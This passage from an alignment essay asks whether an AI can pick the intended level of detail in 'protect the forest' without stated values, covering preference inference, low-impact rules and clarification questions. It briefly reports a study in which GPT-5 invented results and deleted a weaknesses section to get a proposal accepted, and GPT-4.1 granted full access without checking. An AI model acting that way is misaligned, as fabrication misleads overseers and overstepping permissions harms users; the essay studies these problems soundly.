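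The experiment would need models from several families and several training runs of each, because one run might reach the right level by chance. The responses for different levels should have the same length and tone. For comparison, the researchers should include artificial levels that sort the same objects at random into groups of the same size as the natural ones.

In principle, three well-chosen yes-or-no cases are enough to pick one level out of eight. If models needed about three for the natural levels and far more for the random groupings, an agency could select a level with a few judgements, and the shared menu of levels would have saved it most of the work of spelling out its values. If the models needed new answers for every new kind of situation, giving examples would be a slow way of writing out those values.

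## Can the level be chosen without first stating the values?

Deciding cases help only if someone at the agency judges each one. Four proposals would reduce that work. The AI could infer the level from what it knows about the speaker, take on only limited tasks, aim at whatever the rival concepts have in common, or consider several levels and ask when they lead to different answers.

Each proposal needs a source of information about the agency's values, because two agencies with identical woods can intend different levels of detail. Needing this information doesn't by itself make a proposal circular.

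### A test for circularity

A method is circular if using it requires first working out the answer it is supposed to give. For example, someone can learn a friend's date of birth by asking her mother. The mother's answer depends on the date, but the person asking doesn't need to know it. Looking the friend up in an index sorted by date of birth would be circular, because the person would need the date to know where to look.

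*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) making a similar point about cats. Programmers can hardly write a rule that picks out cats in photographs, but they can build a system that learns to do it. The essay also quotes Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, which distinguishes writing down everything people value from writing a procedure that would infer those values from evidence. The procedure could be far shorter, but Arbital adds that as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for one.

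The test is therefore what people would have to state, and whether they could state it before settling the level.

### Inferring the level from the speaker

An AI told to "protect the forest" could read the agency's charter, budgets and staff emails, then work out which level the agency probably meant. Nearly all the information would come from what the AI knows about the agency, since the instruction fits all four levels.

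The proposal doesn't require anyone to write the values down. It draws them from records that people made for other reasons, so it passes the test if an AI can recover goals from such records. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identified a limit on how far an AI can do this.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour is a policy π, a full list of what the person would do in every situation:

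p(R) = π

An observer can see the behaviour but not the planner or the reward function. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose a forester treats infested yews and ignores infested spruces. All four explanations of this behaviour in the table predict the same actions.

| What the forester wants | How the forester plans |
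|---|---|
| To keep every species alive | Sensibly |
| To lose as many species as possible | By reliably choosing the worst action for that goal |
| Nothing | By following a fixed list of actions |
| To perform exactly the actions on that list | By taking whatever is most rewarding at once |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. A beetle outbreak would settle the choice between species and total cover, but not the choice between the rows of this table.

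Scientists usually prefer the simplest of rival explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation in the table generates the forester's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The last two add only a few lines to that description, so they are among the simplest explanations available. The second explanation reverses both the goal and the planning of the first, so it is about as simple as the first. Preferring the simplest explanation is therefore not a reliable way to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

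Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. One critic replied that the same reasoning would undermine physics, where "these events happen" could replace any set of laws and starting conditions, and that the sensible explanation might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, however complex it is. The conjecture remains unproved, but the problem of the opposite goal doesn't depend on it. If reversing everything takes five extra bits, a preference for simplicity makes the unreversed version only 32 times as likely, and nothing guarantees that the unreversed version has the right goal.

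### What the theorem implies about levels

To get further, an observer needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives.

The theorem implies that an AI can't find the intended level from behaviour and simplicity alone. A forester who treats the yews might care about species, or might care about the whole ecosystem but be biased towards famous old trees. Naturalness doesn't solve the problem either. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) concludes that any simple or natural variable drawn from someone's behaviour will typically mix preferences, beliefs and biases. The shared menu of abstractions may well contain a natural concept of how foresters act, but that concept would include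 their mistakes.

The theorem doesn't imply that the agency must state its values. The agency could instead assume, for example, that officials mostly mean what they say when they have time to think, which would let the AI use the charter as evidence. This assumption isn't about forests, and the agency could make it before deciding between species and cover, so it passes the test for circularity. The agency could also use it for thousands of other instructions.

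Researchers can measure some of the mistakes people make without knowing their values. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes studies that gave people tasks with known rewards and used their behaviour to estimate how they plan. An agency could ask its foresters to maximise tree cover in a simulated wood, record where they went wrong, and allow for the same errors when interpreting their real decisions. This assumes that people plan the same way for an assigned goal as for their own.

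Other results show that the assumptions matter more than the amount of data. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a person's choice between two options depends on how much better one is, how much attention the person pays, and which option they would pick by default. Suppose an official picks plan A over plan B 73% of the time. She may prefer plan A, or she may not care and tend to tick the first box on the form. Further choices on the same form can't show which explanation is right.

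*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who assumes only that a person gradually learns to act well. The observer can find out the person's favourite action in each situation, but nothing general about how the person ranks the other actions. This is a serious gap for an AI that might come up with a plan no forester has considered. The observer can estimate the whole reward function under a stronger assumption, that people choose better actions more often according to a precise formula, but real people don't fit the formula exactly.

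*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) also proves a simple form of the limit. If two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that uses only the records will be right no more than half the time in at least one of them. Reliable statements of preference, such as a sentence from each agency's charter, can remove the limit, as can experiments or well-founded assumptions.

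### How much a few assumptions can unlock

In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of biases and real preferences, and the AI then understands what a preference is well enough to learn from psychology papers, novels and the rest of human writing. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are so entangled that the AI's categories are wrong beyond the labeled examples. The AI could read every psychology paper and learn only that people write such things. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the data doesn't clearly define the distinction the AI needs.

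People read one another's preferences quite easily, so an AI might copy the part of the mind that does this. Armstrong replies that this part may be just as entangled with the rest of the mind, and that finding it may require the understanding it was supposed to provide, which would be strictly circular.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, a smoker who buys cigarettes every day but disapproves of the habit gives an AI two views of the same preferences. If biases affect the two views differently, comparing them helps show which parts are bias. The commenter accepts that people would still have to label some biases, but perhaps far fewer.

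### The dispute over what language models already know

If Matthew Barnett was right in 2023 that a model's judgments could soon serve as an adequate statement of human values, language models have largely brought about the optimistic scenario. The model learned those values from text and feedback, without anyone writing them down as a specification, which is how the first proposal is meant to work.

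In Barnett's rough paraphrase, MIRI's researchers replied that the argument was never about whether an AI would understand human values. They attributed about 99% of the difficulty to pointing an AI at any chosen goal and 1% to choosing the right one. Barnett agreed that an AI could understand human values without adopting them, but said that MIRI had also treated specifying the values as hard. He quoted MIRI researcher Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

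Barnett's claim depends on the model giving its verdicts openly. He notes that an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. The model's verdicts are therefore useful only if it has adopted at least the goal of answering honestly.

Another objection is that even an honest model's verdicts may not be accurate enough. One participant in the discussion argued that people have to specify a more powerful optimiser's goal more exactly. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than an ordinary person's judgement. That would probably be good enough to compare the old woodland with the plantation. It might not be good enough for an AI that searches millions of plans for the one its judge rates highest, since the search would also find plans that the judge wrongly rates highly.

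About a year later, Barnett wrote that he still held his view but had expressed it carelessly. He restated it as a claim about behaviour, namely that language models usually do what their users meant and don't follow instructions in a rigidly literal way.

In 2026, the two sides largely agree that models understand what people commonly want, and researchers build on that ability. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) has a model take one plausible interpretation of a customer's goal and choose the next action that would suit it. The evidence on behaviour supports Barnett less well. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), GPT-5 had to get a research proposal accepted. It deleted the section on weaknesses and invented results, raising the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. GPT-5 would surely have called this wrong if asked, so its grasp of human values didn't determine what it did.

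Barnett's argument is strong when applied to choosing a level. A current language model that has read a flood agency's charter would very probably interpret "protect the forest" as being about tree cover. It is still an open question whether the model would then act on that level and keep to it in situations unlike any in its training.

### "What was meant" also has levels

An AI that tries to do what a speaker meant still has to decide what counts as the speaker's meaning. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* lists six degrees, from an AI that understands nothing about human intentions to one that does what people would ask for if they were as smart as it is. Three readings of an instruction matter most here. Suppose an official at a flood agency has told its AI to protect the forest. The words alone leave the level of detail open. The official currently wants as much tree cover as possible.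 On reflection, she might also want several species if she knew that a beetle outbreak could destroy a forest with only one.

So to choose the level for "forest", the AI also has to choose a level for "meant", and that choice depends on values too. Some people would want an AI to act on their better judgement, while others would strongly object to that.

The second choice is much easier to settle, which makes the apparent regress less of a problem. The agency can make that choice once for all its instructions, without deciding anything about trees. Arbital sensibly suggests that when the AI thinks more knowledge would change the user's mind, it should warn the user and not act on the prediction. Under this rule, the AI would tell the official about the beetles and let her decide.

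The higher readings carry further risks. If the AI guesses correctly 99% of the time, people may stop checking its plans, although 99% is far too low for irreversible decisions. A commenter on the 2025 update of *The Plan* doubts that the highest reading, what people would want after ideal reflection, is a simple natural abstraction that an AI would learn without being taught. The commenter also finds it hard to see how engineers would point a search at it. Someone in another discussion argued the opposite, that a given agent's goals are a natural concept with a fairly short mathematical description. Nobody yet has a description that other researchers accept.

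### Giving the AI a limited task

The standard example of a limited task is to put a strawberry on a plate and then stop. The commenter on Steiner's essay who wanted natural abstractions only for such a task had a more useful one in mind, which was to create uploads, or computer emulations of particular people's brains. The uploads would then do the research needed for more ambitious goals.

The uploads would supply the values without anyone having to write them down, so this part isn't circular. Someone would still have to choose whose brains to copy. The commenter acknowledges that uploads would act on their own values, not humanity's, and calls this a governance problem.

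A rough level of detail is enough for the strawberry itself, since hardly anyone minds which strawberry it is. The difficulty is in specifying "no weird side effects". Arbital's *Low impact* explains that counting effects fails because every movement has a tiny gravitational influence on every atom, so every plan gets the same count. Measuring how far atoms move doesn't help much either. The weather is chaotic, so any action eventually rearranges the whole atmosphere, and deliberately causing a hurricane might seem no worse by this measure than waving a hand.

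Measuring changes in familiar quantities causes a different problem. An AI told to cure cancer while changing the world as little as possible might kill enough people to keep the death rate constant. To avoid this, it would need to know that fewer deaths are a welcome consequence of the cure. Arbital concedes that whether a change is acceptable or bad depends on values.

So side effects need their own level of detail. Suppose an AI's quickest way to clear a fallen trunk from a path is to drive a tractor over the wood's only patch of a rare orchid. The plan wouldn't change tree cover or harm any individual tree, but it would wipe out the orchid in that wood. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the example of two chemical reactions, one with toxic waste and one with harmless waste. A measure based only on the size of a change can't distinguish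 them, and specifying the values that would is still an open problem.

*Low impact agency* (2023) accepts that learning what counts as an impact is part of learning values, but argues that it is an easier part. The measure of impact only has to be right for small changes, because the AI will avoid anything the measure rates as large. When people disagree about whether an action has an impact, the measure can count it as having one if anyone would think so. In the wood, the AI could avoid any plan that caused noticeable change at any of the four levels. The agency wouldn't have to choose a level or set any weights, so the rule passes the test for circularity as long as someone can list the levels.

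The rule makes the AI less useful. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that some tasks are impossible without side effects, and that people then have to say how much of them they will tolerate. The rule would work for clearing a path but not for treating a beetle outbreak, because every treatment changes something at some level. Creating the first uploads would change the world enormously, so an AI that avoided all large effects would refuse the task the commenter wanted it for.

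In a related discussion, one participant doubted that anyone could define limited impact without "an awful lot of values information". Another suggested restricting what the AI thinks about, for example to one small volume of space, and thought this would take much less information about values. The first replied that an AI building something in that space could still flood its surroundings with waste heat. The second accepted the danger for an extremely capable AI, but thought the restriction would work for a weakly superhuman one if people also sealed off and monitored the site.

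### Aiming at what the concepts share

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* describes a minimal core of human values, which captures what the various concepts have in common. If the AI aimed at this core, nobody would have to choose between the concepts.

A commenter asked what such a model could be used for. The first answers were that most AIs trained on human data might learn it and that most other models of values imply it. The commenter objected that this explained how to get the core but not what to do with it. The last reply was that optimising for the core would be existentially safe.

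A small calculation suggests when that might be true. Suppose there are three rival concepts of what an agency values. All three share a core, old trees, and each adds one other thing: birds, flowers or footpaths. The agency has 16 units of money, and the benefit from each thing is the square root of the money spent on it. The table compares spending everything on trees with spending 12 units on trees and dividing the rest equally among the other three things. Each plan's benefit is the same whichever concept is right.

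| How the two benefits combine | All 16 units on trees | 12 on trees, 1.33 on each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| The agency adds them | 4 | 4.6 |
| The agency multiplies them, because either is worthless without the other | 0 | 4 |

Aiming at the core loses a little value if the benefits add up, but if they multiply, it destroys all the value under each of the three concepts, even though the core is part of each. Some of the things people value may well multiply. For example, a long life without freedom or company isn't most of a good life. Showing that the core is a safe target therefore requires showing that it contains everything people can't do without, and nobody can show that without already knowing a good deal about human values.

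The result also depends on the list of concepts, since adding a concept can shrink the core but never enlarge it. If the list includes what the smoker does as well as what she says, her health may drop out of the core. People would have to decide which concepts belong on the list. That is a value judgement, though a much smaller one than fully specifying the intended values.

The core may be more useful as a check on plans than as a target. A plan that scores badly on something all the concepts share is almost certainly bad. An AI could reject such plans without anyone deciding between the concepts, but it would still need another way to choose among the remaining plans.

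### Keeping several levels in play

In the remaining proposal, the AI doesn't commit to a level. It acts when every plausible level leads to the same action and otherwise asks. Putting out a fire is right at all four levels, so the AI would do it. When the beetles arrive, it would ask the agency. The agency conveys its values through its answers and doesn't have to list them in advance.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has an AI keep a set of weighted interpretations and ask only if the answer is likely to be worth more than the question costs. The standard formula for what a perfectly reliable answer is worth is

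value of asking = Σ P(L) · maxₐ U(a, L) − maxₐ Σ P(L) · U(a, L)

Here P(L) is the probability that the agency means level L, and U(a, L) is how good plan *a* is if the agency means L. The first term is the expected result when the AI learns the level before choosing a plan, and the second is the expected result when it has to choose without knowing the level.

If the agency cares only about cover, plan A, the old woodland, is worth 900 hectares and plan B, the plantation, is worth 1,000. If it also values each species at ten hectares, plan A is worth 1,300 and plan B is worth 1,010.

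| Chance that the agency cares only about cover | Best guess | Expected value of guessing | Expected value after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Plan A | 1,100 | 1,150 | 50 |
| 90% | Plan B | 1,001 | 1,030 | 29 |
| 99% | Plan B | 1,000.1 | 1,003 | 2.9 |

Even when the AI is 99% sure, asking the question is still worth nearly three hectares of forest, which far outweighs the effort of writing a short email.

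These figures depend on a common scale for the two levels. If the AI multiplied every value under the second level by ten, its best guess at 90% would switch to plan A. Facts about the forest don't set that scale, so this step also requires some information about values. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) avoids the problem by considering only how uncertain it is about a person's goal. It asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs the penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after its last question. This works in a kitchen, where the robot might ask whether a dish should be warm or chilled. But it would treat the same amount of uncertainty the same way for an ancient woodland as for breakfast, even though much more is at stake.

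An AI that acted only when all the levels agreed wouldn't need a common scale, but it would ask more questions. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions a year, and each additional level independently disagrees with the first on 1% of them. In the first year, it would have to ask about 30 questions with four levels and about 630 with 100 levels. An AI that used each answer to rule out levels would need far fewer, and seven ideal yes-or-no questions could pick out one level out of 100. Even so, the number of questions is much lower if the levels are few and separate, as Wentworth expects.

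People may not put up with many questions. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that many users don't want to watch an AI agent while it works. Waiting for an answer also does harm, because beetles keep spreading while an official is on holiday. Current agents also don't reliably ask. In another example from *Just Do It!?*, a user wanted to share notes with someone they hardly knew, and GPT-4.1 gave that person full access without checking.

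The AI may also ask about the wrong things. *The Pointers Problem* imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. A genocide is taking place in one of them, but the person doesn't notice because the AI didn't know this difference was worth pointing out. An agency could likewise approve a plan for the wood without realising it would wipe out the orchids.

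Arbital offers two partial remedies that need little information about values. The AI could report every large effect of a plan in order of size, even if it can't tell which effects are bad. It could also compare what it expects to happen with what it thinks the officials expect, and tell them about any difference. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* adds a simple rule that the AI should always ask before it develops new technology or takes control of new resources. These rules would catch some mistakes that a list of levels would miss, including cases where every level on the list gives the same result for a plan but the intended level isn't on the list.
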